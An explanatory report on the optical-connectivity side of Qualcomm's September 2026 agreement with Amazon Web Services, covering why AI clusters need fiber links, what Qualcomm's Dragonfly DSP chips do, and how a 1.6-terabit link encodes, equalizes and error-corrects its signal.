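# Optical data-center networking in the Amazon–Qualcomm agreement of September 2026

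## The agreement and the basics of optical links in AI data centers

On 8 September 2026, Qualcomm, a chip designer best known for smartphone processors and modems, announced a collaboration with Amazon on hardware for the data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Qualcomm (2026) said the collaboration covers custom chips for AI inference (running trained models) and optical connectivity, the equipment that carries data between machines as light. It described optical speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second, with faster links in later generations.

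Amazon could buy up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's data-center chips and related products, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon*. That figure is a ceiling, not an order. Qualcomm also gave Amazon a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at a fixed price. Amazon earns this right in steps through "certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders, and actual purchases", according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. Up to $60 billion of spending counts toward those steps. On the day of the announcement, Qualcomm's finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, spoke of a potential revenue opportunity over time, as Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal* (2026) reported. The ceiling covers both inference chips and optical parts, and the announcement gives no split between them.

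### Why one model needs many chips

An accelerator is a chip for running AI models, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Amazon's own Trainium. The largest models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple lower bound on how many a model needs, which is the memory the model takes up divided by the usable memory of one accelerator. The model's memory is the number of parameters (the values it learns in training) times the bytes each one takes up, plus working memory. The usable memory is commonly 80 to 90 percent of an accelerator's total.

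The paper's worked example is Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. The newer B200 has 180 gigabytes, which lowers the minimum to six. These counts leave out the memory the model uses while answering, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

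Recent open models are several times larger. Xu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 would need 39 B200s at two bytes per parameter and with 80 percent of memory usable. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut that to ten.

The number of GPUs needed for training depends much more on computing speed than on memory. About 102 H100s would have enough memory to train Llama 3.1. Meta used more than 16,000, and Xu and colleagues estimate that finishing in sixty days would take about 18,500.

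Chips that share a model have to pass intermediate results to one another. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators each do part of a single calculation and must combine their partial answers before the next one starts. In expert parallelism, each accelerator holds some of a model's specialized sub-networks, and pieces of text travel to whichever chip holds the right sub-network and then return. During inference, these exchanges add directly to the user's wait for the first word and for every word after it.

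The problem is worse when an AI cluster, many servers networked to work on one job, is training a model. No processor can move on until all of them have finished exchanging data, so a single slow link can hold up the whole group. This is one reason Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* that data movement can limit the use of accelerators more than computation does.

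### Where copper gives out

Copper is the natural choice for short links because the data starts and ends as electrical signals, so it needs no conversion. But copper's losses rise with frequency. At higher data rates, the signal fades over a shorter distance, neighboring wires interfere more, and reflections from connectors blur one symbol into the next.

Engineers quote these limits per lane, one of the parallel channels that make up a link. A passive copper cable, which contains no chips, reaches just under one meter at 200 gigabits per second per lane, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), a paper that argues for optical links based on a small, cheap type of laser. Chips that regenerate the signal extend the reach to three meters but use an extra 1.1 picojoules per bit, or about 1.8 watts for every 1.6 terabits per second. On a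 circuit board, the fastest signals reach only tens of centimeters, according to Huang and colleagues.

Marvell's *Optical DSPs*, a product page from one of the main makers of chips for optical links, puts copper's useful limit higher, at about ten meters, but gives no data rate. At the newest lane speeds, one to three meters is the better guide. A rack is roughly two meters tall, so copper can serve one rack and perhaps its neighbor. Slides that Qualcomm (2026) showed investors in June name two successors to plain copper cable: active electrical cables, which have signal-processing chips in their ends, and optical links.

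Fiber carries a signal farther than copper because it loses less of the signal along the way. Over paths of 100 meters to two kilometers, Huang and colleagues give a total loss of 4 to 6 decibels, connectors included, so between a quarter and two-fifths of the light still arrives. Copper at the same lane rate would lose the signal within the first few meters. Light in glass moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which is no faster than a signal in a good copper cable.

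An optical link has to convert the signal between electrical and optical form at each end. This requires a light source, a detector and electronics to clean up the signal, and those electronics use power and add delay. These drawbacks outweigh the benefits over half a meter, but at these speeds optics are the only option over fifty meters.

### The path of one bit

Suppose an accelerator in one server needs to send a partial result to another accelerator a few rows away. The result first crosses the server's circuit board to a network card, which puts the data into packets and attaches a destination address. Network-chip companies sell these cards, and some cloud companies design their own. Inside a chip, data moves along many slow parallel wires. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) merges the data into a few very fast streams to leave the chip and splits it again on arrival.

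The fast stream then enters an optical module, or transceiver, a finger-sized metal device that usually plugs into the card or a switch. It first passes through the module's optical DSP, or digital signal processor, a chip that cleans up, retimes and encodes the signal. Marvell and Broadcom are the established suppliers of these chips, and in Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS*, analyst Brendan Burke describes Qualcomm as the challenger. Qualcomm's technology comes from Alphawave Semi, a connectivity-chip company it bought for $2.4 billion in 2025.

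The DSP's output is electrical, although news coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon* (2026), often loosely describes the DSP as the chip that turns electricity into light. A driver amplifies the DSP's signal and either applies it to a modulator, which varies the light from a laser, or uses it to vary the laser's own current. Marvell lists drivers as separate products but also builds them into some of its DSPs. Optical-component companies such as Coherent make the lasers. Module makers put the laser, the chips and the optics into one housing and sell the finished device. These roles overlap, and Marvell, for example, also sells complete modules for long distances.

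The bit leaves the module as light and travels through a fiber-optic cable. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 Amazon agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from Corning, a leading manufacturer of such cable. At the far end, a second module reverses the process. A photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP recovers the bits.

That second module sits in a switch, a box whose central chip reads each packet's address and sends the packet out through the right port. Broadcom is a major supplier of switch chips. A normal switch works on electrical signals, so a third module turns the bit back into light and sends it over another fiber to a fourth module in the destination server. The bit then passes through the network card to the second accelerator. Each module contains a transmitter and a receiver, so replies can travel the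 other way at the same time.

One switch therefore means two fiber links and four modules. A large cluster has layers of switches, and a packet that crosses three switches on an all-fiber route passes through eight modules, each with its own laser and, in the usual design, its own DSP. Optical circuit switches are an exception. They redirect the light itself, which saves a conversion, but they set up paths in advance and do not read individual packets. Many clouds that specialize in machine learning use them to connect racks, according to *PCCL* (2025), a paper on communication between accelerators.

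### Rack, building and campus

The equipment needed to carry data depends on how far the data has to travel. Tightly coupled links among a small group of accelerators form the scale-up network, which mostly fits inside a rack. A more general network, called the scale-out network, joins those groups and usually runs between racks.

| Where the link runs | Typical length | Usual medium |
|---|---|---|
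| Within a rack | Millimeters to several meters (Huang and colleagues) | Copper |
| Between racks in a building | 1 meter to 2 kilometers (Huang and colleagues); mostly up to about 500 meters (Marvell) | Fiber, with modules that vary the brightness of the light; copper for the shortest runs |
| Between buildings on a campus | Up to 10 kilometers (Huang and colleagues); 2 to 20 kilometers (Marvell) | Fiber, with longer-reach modules |

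The campus figures differ partly because Huang and colleagues treat a campus as the far end of the scale-out network, while Marvell describes the range of a particular type of chip. Links between distant data centers are another class. They span tens of kilometers to more than a thousand and use more complex equipment.

Racks still use copper internally for reasons besides price. An accelerator exchanges far more data with its close neighbors than with the rest of the cluster. Huang and colleagues give the example of an accelerator with 1.8 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth, counting both directions. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, it needs 36 lanes each way, or four and a half 1.6-terabit optical modules. Delay also matters more in scale-up links, so Huang and colleagues consider power-intensive DSPs unacceptable there.

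This division is becoming harder to maintain because a group of accelerators too large for one rack is also too large for passive copper. Xu and colleagues' definition of a scale-up network already allows it to extend across several racks. Several of the designs researchers propose for such groups use optical links without a full DSP at each end.

Fiber is already routine between racks, and buyers choose modules by reach. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on cheap optical switches for AI training, cites 800-gigabit modules that come in versions for 100 meters, 500 meters and two kilometers. All three would plug into the same kind of port, but they differ in optics and fiber type.

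Light sent between buildings travels farther and arrives weaker and more distorted, so the modules need a more capable way of encoding data. Distance also adds a delay that no module can remove. Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so a ten-kilometer link adds about 50 microseconds, not counting delays from switches and DSPs. That hardly matters when sending a large file, but it is a strong reason to keep chips close together if they have to combine partial results many times for each word of output.

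### What "1.6T" measures

An optical module labeled 1.6T carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, usually over eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second each. A byte is eight bits, so 1.6 terabits per second equals 200 gigabytes per second.

Earlier modules are named the same way. An 800G module moves 800 gigabits per second, typically over eight lanes of 100, as in the products that *ACOS* cites. A 400G module moves half as much, over eight lanes of 50 or four of 100. At two bytes a parameter, Kimi K3 occupies 5.6 terabytes. Copying it over a single fully used link would take 112 seconds at 400G, 56 at 800G and 28 at 1.6T.

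The industry could in principle have doubled the rate by doubling the number of lanes. But the front of a switch can fit only so many connectors, and the edge of an accelerator only so many contacts, so Huang and colleagues say that adding lanes cannot continue indefinitely. The last two doublings have relied largely on faster lanes. Copper's reach shrinks with each increase in lane speed, so moving from 800G to 1.6T also means using fiber for some links that could have used copper in an older generation.

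The data rate describes the capacity of one module, not how far its signal can travel or how much the whole network can carry. A 1.6T module for use inside a building can differ quite a lot internally from a 1.6T module for use across a campus. A switch with 64 ports at 1.6T handles 102.4 terabits per second in each direction, and a cluster contains many such switches. A higher rate lets more bits travel at once but doesn't reduce the travel time of each bit.

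To reach 1.6T, Qualcomm has to catch up with suppliers that were already selling chips for 1.6T modules when it and Amazon announced their work. Marvell, for example, offers one chip for links inside data centers and another for campuses. Futurum describes 1.6T as the leading edge of a transition that AWS needs to make.

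## What Qualcomm is to supply

Qualcomm's press release has only a few lines on optics. Qualcomm wrote that its joint work with Amazon includes "optical connectivity solutions extending up to 1.6T", along with later generations, and would use Qualcomm's SerDes and optical DSP technologies. It also wrote that the resulting products will support connections "within Amazon data center networks". The release contains no product name, volume, price or delivery date for the optical part.

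In this wording, "solutions" could mean chips, finished modules, cables or circuit designs. "Up to 1.6T" is only an upper limit, so 800G and even 400G parts would also fit. The location is also unclear, since a data-center network can include links between buildings on a campus.

Qualcomm was firmer about the inference chips, which it described as "customized silicon at scale" over several generations. It then introduced the optical work with "In addition". An agreement to work together on optics is not an order for optical products. Futurum analyst Daniel Newman noted, in remarks carried by Fierce Network, that 3.75 million of the warrant shares had already vested on Amazon's initial purchase commitments. But the warrant covers the whole deal, so the vesting doesn't show whether any of those commitments were for optics.

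Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president at AWS and the only Amazon executive quoted in the release, spoke of "customized silicon and advanced connectivity" but did not mention optics, a data rate or Qualcomm's DSPs.

### Production, revenue and unnamed customers

Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, gave investors more detail the same day at a Goldman Sachs technology conference. As Fierce Network summarized it, Qualcomm will provide "multi-generational, multi-product manufacturing for Amazon". Palkhiwala said that revenue from Amazon would start in the December quarter and that "we are already in production with them".

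"Multi-product" could mean several inference chips, or it could equally mean that the optical parts were in production too. None of the remarks Fierce Network quoted mentions optics. The closest is Palkhiwala's reference to Qualcomm's strengths "both from a compute and a connectivity perspective", made while listing what the company brings to "our custom silicon engagement". Any custom AI chip needs SerDes circuits to move data on and off it, so "connectivity" here may refer to part of the inference chip.

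According to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the company's 29 July call with analysts, chief executive Cristiano Amon had already said that two custom-chip projects would bring in revenue in the December quarter. Qualcomm had already begun producing the wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Palkhiwala added that both customers were global hyperscalers (operators of very large data centers) and that Qualcomm had purchase orders from them. Six weeks later, he gave the same start date and production status for Amazon. The simplest explanation is that Amazon is one of those two customers and that the production was of custom chips. NAND Research's analyst note, *Qualcomm & AWS Ink Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Silicon*, also links the first revenue from the agreement to the custom chips.

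Qualcomm's schedule for the 1.6T parts supports the same conclusion. At an investor day on 24 June, Tony Pialis, who founded Alphawave Semi and now runs Qualcomm's data-center business, said that the first generation of DSPs, for 800G links, was already in production and that the second would follow by the end of the year (transcript in Qualcomm 2026). The second generation's lanes run at 224 gigabits per second, which is the raw speed of a 1.6T link's nominal 200-gigabit lanes when error-correction data is included. Qualcomm was therefore probably not yet making 1.6T chips in volume in early September. If Palkhiwala's remark did cover an optical part, it was more likely an 800G one.

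Pialis also mentioned customers without naming them. One major hyperscaler had tested and approved the connectivity products, and Pialis expected meaningful revenue from this over the next four quarters. The second generation also had a "lead hyperscaler win", possibly with the same company. Either customer could be Amazon. If Amazon was the lead customer for the second generation, some of the business announced in September was business Qualcomm had already won by June.

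The first customer is harder to identify as Amazon. Pialis's four quarters began in July, and Palkhiwala expected no revenue from Amazon before October. Amazon could still have been that customer if it got the chips through module makers, because they would have paid Qualcomm. Otherwise, another hyperscaler approved the technology first, which would contradict NAND Research's description of the Amazon agreement as the first commercial validation of what Qualcomm bought with Alphawave.

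When Qualcomm reported its results on 4 November, Amon said that the company had recently struck a deal with an unnamed global hyperscaler for optical connectivity chips, according to Wheatley (2026), in *The chips are down*. This customer seems more likely to be a second hyperscaler than Amazon, whose deal was then eight weeks old. Qualcomm had already announced Amazon by name, with a supporting statement from AWS, and had no obvious reason to withhold the name now.

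Amon also told the analysts, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue". Wheatley quotes this right after describing the optical deal, but Amon may have meant the data-center business or the whole company. In July, Palkhiwala said that supply constraints were speeding up the decline in Qualcomm's sales to Apple. Qualcomm relies on outside manufacturers such as TSMC to make its chips. If the shortage extends to the optical DSPs, factory capacity could limit how quickly AWS gets them.

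Qualcomm was already selling to data centers before any Amazon revenue was due. Wheatley gives its data-center revenue as $650 million for the quarter that ended in September. Some of this presumably came from DSPs, because connectivity was the only one of the four data-center product lines that Qualcomm had scheduled for fiscal 2026. The total may also include older Alphawave custom-chip projects and early sales of AI accelerators.

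### The Dragonfly connectivity chips

Qualcomm acquired this product line when it bought Alphawave for about $2.4 billion. Converge Digest reported that the purchase closed in Qualcomm's first fiscal quarter of 2026 (October to December 2025). Pialis told investors in late June that he had been at Qualcomm for six months, which suggests the purchase closed in December.

Alphawave Semi's *PAM4 and Coherent-lite DSPs Powering AI & Hyperscale Data Centers* introduced three families of DSPs. O-Wave chips were for ordinary optical modules, Co-Wave chips for longer optical links, and Cu-Wave chips, named after the chemical symbol for copper, for active electrical cables. Qualcomm now sells the line under its data-center brand, Dragonfly, and has kept the families' initials in the chip names. Qualcomm's *DSPs powering AI and hyperscale data centers* lists five chips: the O100 and O200, the CO400,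 and the CU100 and CU200.

Four of the five use PAM4, which signals with four levels of brightness or voltage, so each symbol carries two bits. The CO400 uses coherent-lite signaling, a simplified form of a long-distance technique that encodes data in the phase and polarization of light as well as its brightness.

| Chip | Signaling | Total data rate | Reach | Process | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
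| O100 | PAM4, 100G per lane | 800G or 400G | Up to 2 km | 4 nm | Optical modules |
| O200 | PAM4, 200G per lane | 1.6T or 800G | Up to 2 km | 3 nm | Optical modules |
| CO400 | Coherent-lite, 400G per wavelength | 800G | Up to 20 km | 5 nm | Optical modules for links between buildings |
| CU100 | PAM4, 100G per lane | 800G | About 3 m | Not given | Active electrical cables |
| CU200 | PAM4, 200G per lane | 1.6T | About 3 m | Not given | Active electrical cables |

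The process is the generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation. The two-kilometer reach comes from slides Qualcomm showed in June and applies to its PAM4 optical products as a class. Alphawave gave the three-meter figure for its electrical cables in general. The totals for the two copper chips assume eight lanes, which matches the 800G and 1.6T cables on Qualcomm's roadmap.

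The model numbers give the data rate of one lane or one wavelength, not the chip's total. Qualcomm's *O200*, the chip's product page, lists it for 1.6T and 800G modules, and it is the only optical DSP in the range that Qualcomm lists for 1.6T. The CO400 has the highest model number but only half the O200's top data rate, because it sends just two wavelengths of 400 gigabits each. Qualcomm's *CO400* lists that chip's main application as 800G modules with a reach of up to 20 kilometers.

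Some coverage of the Amazon deal featured the CO400 instead. SiliconANGLE called it Qualcomm's most advanced optical DSP and noted that its range of about 12 miles suits it to linking data centers. The CO400 has the most complex signaling in the line, but the O200 is ahead in data rate and manufacturing process. The release doesn't connect the CO400 to Amazon, and the chip's 800G maximum is below the only speed Qualcomm specified.

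Alphawave may have added to the confusion by advertising "800G and 1.6T at up to 20 km". Its product line includes both 1.6T speeds and a 20 km reach, but on different chips. Qualcomm's roadmap has no long-reach 1.6T module until 2028.

The O200 is therefore the obvious candidate for the first 1.6T parts. It also works at the two previous PAM4 lane speeds, 100 and 50 gigabits per second, so AWS could use it for slower links and in new modules that have to communicate with older equipment. Links that will stay at 800G or below could use Qualcomm's previous-generation chip, which Qualcomm's *O100* lists for 800G and 400G modules. The announcement's wording covers only optical connections, so it doesn't include the CU100 and CU200, although AWS could still buy them separately.

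This is a young product line. Pialis admitted in June to having talked for two years about getting it into production. Qualcomm has owned the technology for less than a year, and the 1.6T generation had no record of large-scale use when Amazon signed. By "future-generation solutions" Qualcomm probably means the later products on its roadmap, starting with 3.2T modules and cables in 2028, which are currently listed as in development.

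### Chips, modules or circuit designs

In the most ordinary arrangement, Qualcomm would sell DSPs to optical module makers, which would sell the modules to AWS. This fits well with Qualcomm's product pages, which list the O200's use as optical modules in three standard housings (OSFP, QSFP and XPO), so a module maker could design it into a product for any customer. On the July call, Amon included SerDes connectivity among Qualcomm's "merchant platforms", which in the chip industry means standard products for general sale. It would also be natural for a hyperscaler to "qualify" a DSP that it never buys directly, since a faulty DSP could take down its links regardless of who made the module.

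This arrangement fits less well with a direct collaboration between Qualcomm and Amazon, because a chip supplier can sell to module makers without a joint announcement with the end customer. Perhaps Amazon's only role is to tell its module suppliers to use Qualcomm's DSP, which would be worth a great deal to Qualcomm and would not require AWS to design anything.

AWS could also specify its own modules, choose the DSP and pay a manufacturer to assemble them. This would better fit the descriptions of joint work, and NAND Research even says that the two companies will "co-develop" the optical products. AWS might then use the standard O200 or ask for a modified one. Qualcomm's slides describe a custom-design service in which the customer can provide anything from a written specification to a finished chip layout, and Qualcomm takes the design to high-volume production. The slides present this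 service as part of the custom-silicon business, but add that such projects can expand into optics and connectivity. There is no direct evidence that AWS has asked for its own DSP. A new chip design would also take time, and the O200 is already on sale.

NAND Research describes the optical part as "1.6T optical connectivity modules built on Alphawave's SerDes and optical DSP IP". The release supports the description of the underlying technology but doesn't mention modules. Qualcomm's roadmap slide labels its contents as optical and electrical DSPs, so entries such as "1.6T Optical Modules/AOCs" more likely refer to the devices that the DSPs go into than to products that Qualcomm sells. An AOC, or active optical cable, is a fiber with a module permanently attached at each end.

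To sell finished modules, Qualcomm would also need lasers, detectors, fiber connections and an assembly line, none of which is among the five Dragonfly products. Pialis did say that the team had worked for more than five years on silicon photonics (building optical parts on silicon chips). The slides also include "optical engines" for placing optics in the same package as a processor or switch chip, but these are a different product from a plug-in module. A module's price covers the laser, the optics and the assembly as well as the DSP, so if another company builds the modules, much of what AWS spends on them will not go to Qualcomm.

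The remaining possibility is a license that would let AWS, or a chip company working for AWS, build Qualcomm's SerDes or DSP circuits into other chips. The phrase "SerDes and optical DSP technologies" would suit such a deal, and the closing slide of the data-center presentation lists four levels of product for customers: "IP" (circuit designs for other companies to use), "silicon", "cards" and "racks". Alphawave advertised its DSPs as products of its expertise in SerDes designs, and Pialis said he had worked with Qualcomm for years as a supplier before joining it.

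However, a license alone would not fit the rest of the evidence well. Palkhiwala spoke of manufacturing, though probably about the inference chips. Under a license, the customer has to get the chips made, so the supply shortage that Amon described in November would not affect Qualcomm's side of the deal. Qualcomm's SerDes circuits may well reach Amazon inside the custom inference chips, but the release treats the optical work as a separate item.

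Qualcomm will most likely supply DSP chips for modules that another company builds. The release refers to DSP technology, Qualcomm's current products are DSPs, and Wheatley's account of the November deal also refers to chips, even if that customer was not Amazon. It is unclear whether AWS or a module maker will specify the modules and pay Qualcomm. AWS may buy standard modules for most links and specify its own where its network needs something unusual.

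If the supply does consist of chips, optics would probably account for a minor share of the $60 billion ceiling. Alphawave's page carries a forecast by Vladimir Kozlov, chief executive of the market-research firm LightCounting, that sales of PAM4 and coherent-lite DSPs across all suppliers and customers would pass $4 billion by 2028. Ten years at that level would come to $40 billion, which Qualcomm would share with Marvell and Broadcom. The forecast predates Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave, and the market may have outgrown it. Qualcomm estimates a $65 billion connectivity market by fiscal 2029, but that figure is not comparable with Kozlov's because Qualcomm's connectivity business ranges from links between chips in one package to campus optics. Even if DSP sales were several times Kozlov's figure, the inference chips would have to make up most of Amazon's purchases for it to reach the ceiling.

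## How the chips in a 1.6-terabit optical link work

The Dragonfly O200 is the obvious 1.6T chip to use as an example, although AWS has not confirmed using or planning to use it. Qualcomm publishes a list of the chip's functions but no test results. Most of those functions follow from the Ethernet standard for this speed, so the standard's drafts and other companies' documents describe what the O200 has to do.

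The digital signal processor (DSP) chip sits between an electrical connection to the host (the switch or network card that holds the module) and an optical connection to the fiber. Both connections distort the signal. The DSP corrects the distortion after each one, and an error-correcting code repairs most of the remaining errors.

### The speed of one lane

A lane's nominal 200 gigabits per second counts only useful data. The signal itself runs faster because the host adds extra bits before sending anything. To every 256 bits of data it adds one bit that marks the block as ordinary data or control information. It then applies a code known as KP4, which handles data in ten-bit units. For every 514 units of data, the host computes 30 check units and sends all 544. The lane therefore runs at

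200 × 257/256 × 544/514 = 212.5 gigabits per second.

Since 514 is twice 257, the two fractions multiply to exactly 17/16, an overhead of 6.25 percent. At two bits per PAM4 symbol, the lane sends 106.25 billion symbols per second (106.25 gigabaud). Each symbol lasts 9.4 picoseconds, in which light travels about two millimeters in fiber.

Some optical links add a second code inside the module, called the inner code, which appends eight check bits to every 120 bits. Farhood, Bliss and colleagues (2023) proposed this scheme to IEEE, which writes the Ethernet standards, in *Concatenated FEC baseline proposal for 200Gb/s per Lane IM-DD Optical PMD*. The four co-authors worked for Marvell, Broadcom, MaxLinear and Alphawave, and the listed supporters included an Amazon engineer. The proposal gives the resulting symbol rate as 113.3333 gigabaud. Multiplying by 120/128 to remove the inner code's share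 gives 106.25 gigabaud, which confirms the calculation above. A little padding raises the 113.3333-gigabaud rate to a whole multiple of a standard 156.25-megahertz clock.

| Step | Multiply by | Gigabits per second per lane | Gigabaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful data | – | 200 | – |
| Block marking | 257/256 | 200.78 | – |
| KP4 code | 544/514 | 212.5 | 106.25 |
| Inner code, on some optical links | 128/120 | 226.67 | 113.33 |
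| Padding | 1,089/1,088 | 226.875 | 113.4375 |

With the inner code, the eight lanes together carry 1.815 terabits per second to deliver 1.6. The "224G" on Qualcomm's roadmap is the industry's name for this class of circuit, not the exact rate of either version.

The eight lanes do not have to form a single connection. Kerner (2026) notes in *The race to 1.6T* that some equipment with 1.6 terabits of capacity splits it among slower ports. Juniper's *1.6T Know Your Transceiver*, for example, describes a module that works as two separate 800G interfaces. The O200 allows this kind of split because each lane has an independent clock.

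### From the host to the module

The host's SerDes sends the eight streams across a circuit board to the module. According to Qualcomm, the O200 can handle 40 decibels of loss on this electrical side, measured between the two chips' solder bumps. A loss of 40 decibels leaves one ten-thousandth of the power, or one hundredth of the voltage. A one-volt swing would arrive as ten millivolts, with about three millivolts between neighboring PAM4 levels.

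That figure normally applies at half the symbol rate, about 53 gigahertz here, which is the frequency of the signal's fastest changes. Qualcomm doesn't specify the frequency, but *Beyond 200-Gb/s PAM4 ADC and DAC-Based Transceiver for Wireline and Linear Optics* reports the same 40-decibel limit at half the symbol rate for another 3-nanometer design. MediaTek reports a 4-nanometer SerDes that worked over more than 50 decibels of loss at 212.5 gigabits per second, with 2.5 wrong bits per million. The O200's figure is therefore good but not exceptional.

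Forty decibels is also more than a module right next to a switch chip should need. Design & Reuse's *Connecting the Digital World* gives a total budget of 16 decibels for that short route in the previous generation, at 100 gigabits per lane, including about 6.5 for the chip's package. Loss is greater at 200 gigabits because the frequency is higher, but 40 decibels belongs to the long-reach class. Telecompaper's *OIF issues 224G electrical interconnect specifications under CEI 6.0 standard* describes that class as covering copper cables and backplanes, the boards that connect other boards. An O200 module could therefore sit far from the switch chip, or on a cheaper board with higher losses.

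Because the board weakens high frequencies most, it also smears each symbol into the next. Suppose a symbol leaves an echo half its height in the following time slot. A feed-forward equalizer removes the echo by subtracting half of the previous reading from the current one. This leaves a smaller echo of an earlier symbol, which further corrections keep shrinking. Each correction also adds noise from the earlier reading it uses, and canceling this echo completely increases the noise power by a third.

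A decision-feedback equalizer subtracts half of the previous symbol's decided value, which contains no noise. If that decision was wrong, the next correction is wrong too, so errors come in bursts. Real channels have longer and less regular echoes, and equalizing them gets harder as speed increases. *Performance Optimization of Short Reach Optical Interconnects based on Direct Detection* (2026) describes how strong equalization at 400 gigabits per lane amplifies noise and significantly increases power use.

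After the DSP recovers the bits, it resends them on a clean clock. This step, called retiming, removes the small timing errors that build up along the board. Without it, the optical side would add its own timing errors to those from the electrical side.

### Four levels of light

The DSP now encodes the bits as PAM4 again to drive the light. PAM4 fits four levels into the range where a simpler signal would use two, one for 0 and one for 1, so the gap between neighboring levels is a third as large. To keep the same margin against errors, the noise voltage must fall to a third and the noise power to a ninth, a penalty of 9.5 decibels in signal-to-noise ratio.

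PAM4 offsets part of this penalty because it needs half as many symbols per second. Its receiver can use half the bandwidth, which lets in about half the noise and reduces the net penalty to about 6.5 decibels. Copper also weakens the lower-frequency signal less. Two-level signaling at 212.5 gigabits per second would need components that respond well at 106 gigahertz instead of 53, which is a worse problem than the smaller gaps between PAM4's levels.

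If the light levels from darkest to brightest stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10, neighboring levels differ in only one bit. When noise makes the receiver misread a level, the receiver usually picks a neighboring one, so normally only one bit is wrong instead of two.

The O200 amplifies this signal with a built-in driver, which has a three-volt swing and saves the module maker a separate chip. The driver supports two kinds of modulator:

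- An externally modulated laser, or EML, combines a laser that shines steadily with a section that absorbs more or less light as the voltage changes. Each lane generally has its own laser.
- A silicon-photonics modulator usually splits a beam in two, uses the voltage to delay one half slightly, and recombines them. Depending on the delay, the two halves reinforce or cancel each other.

Separate modulators allow several lanes to share a laser. *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025) notes that one or two lasers can supply eight channels on parallel fibers, which leaves fewer lasers to fail. That experiment used lithium niobate modulators, but silicon modulators can share a laser in the same way.

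These links use light near 1,310 nanometers, where ordinary fiber spreads pulses very little. Over two kilometers or less, the fiber is often a smaller problem than the parts at its ends. Huang and colleagues point out that at 200 gigabits per lane, the modulator, the photodetector and their circuits can all limit how fast the link responds. A slow response smears the symbols much as the circuit board did.

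The second module's DSP measures the amplified signal from the photodiode about once per symbol or more often, equalizes it, and estimates which of the four levels the first module sent.

### Reading blurred symbols together

Qualcomm lists maximum likelihood sequence detection (MLSD) for this step. An ordinary detector identifies one symbol at a time and treats the echo of earlier symbols as interference. MLSD compares whole sequences and uses the echo as evidence, since it carries information about those symbols.

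In this example, the levels are numbered 0 to 3, and the echo is half-height, as before. The transmitter sends a 0, then a 2, then a 1. Without noise, the receiver would read the last two as 2.00 and 2.00, because half of the 2 is added to the 1. With noise, it reads them as 1.45 and 2.05.

Deciding one symbol at a time, the receiver rounds 1.45 to 1. It subtracts half of that from the second reading, gets 1.55 and rounds up to 2. Its answer is 1, 2, so both symbols are wrong. MLSD instead works out what each possible pair should have produced and adds up the squared differences from the actual readings:

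| Possible pair | Expected readings | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0.305 |
| 1, 2 | 1.00 and 2.50 | 0.405 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 and 1.50 | 0.505 |
| 2, 2 | 2.00 and 3.00 | 1.205 |

The other twelve pairs fit worse than the best three. The pair 2, 1 has the smallest sum, and it is correct. The first reading alone pointed slightly toward 1, but the second reading contained enough of the first symbol to outweigh that evidence.

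A sequence of ten PAM4 symbols has more than a million possible values, so a chip can't test them all. The usual shortcut, the Viterbi algorithm, keeps only the best sequence ending in each of the four levels and extends those four when the next reading arrives. With an echo one symbol long, this takes 16 comparisons per symbol, or 1.7 trillion per second on every lane at 106.25 gigabaud. The count quadruples if the detector has to handle an echo two symbols long, so designers usually use an equalizer to shorten the echo first.

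The benefit of sequence detection depends on the channel. In simulations of electrical lanes at about twice the O200's speed, *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (2026) found that PAM4 needed a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels with decision feedback and 29 with sequence detection to reach the KP4 limit. That 1.8-decibel difference means sequence detection could tolerate about 50 percent more noise power. Qualcomm calls its version "low-power" but does not state its gain or power use. For the O100, whose lanes run at half the O200's speed, Qualcomm does not list MLSD, KP4, an inner code or a 40-decibel reach.

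### How KP4 repairs what is left

Some symbols will still be wrong, and the receiver uses the KP4 check units to correct them. The check units work like extra points on a graph. Two points determine a straight line. If a sender transmits four points on a line and noise moves one of them, the other three still lie on the original line, and no other line passes through three of the received points. The receiver can therefore identify the stray point and restore it.

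KP4 corrects errors using a curve fixed by 514 values. The host sends 544 points on this curve, each as a ten-bit unit. Two different curves of this type can agree at no more than 513 points, so any two valid blocks differ in at least 31 units. If up to 15 units arrive wrong, the received block differs from the correct one in at most 15 units and from every other valid block in at least 16, so the decoder can identify the correct block. This is not guaranteed if 16 or more units are wrong.

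A ten-bit unit counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong. A burst of 141 damaged bits in a row touches at most 15 units, so KP4 can repair it, but it can't repair 16 single wrong bits in 16 different units. The host interleaves several blocks, sending parts of each in turn, so that the errors from a long burst are spread across them.

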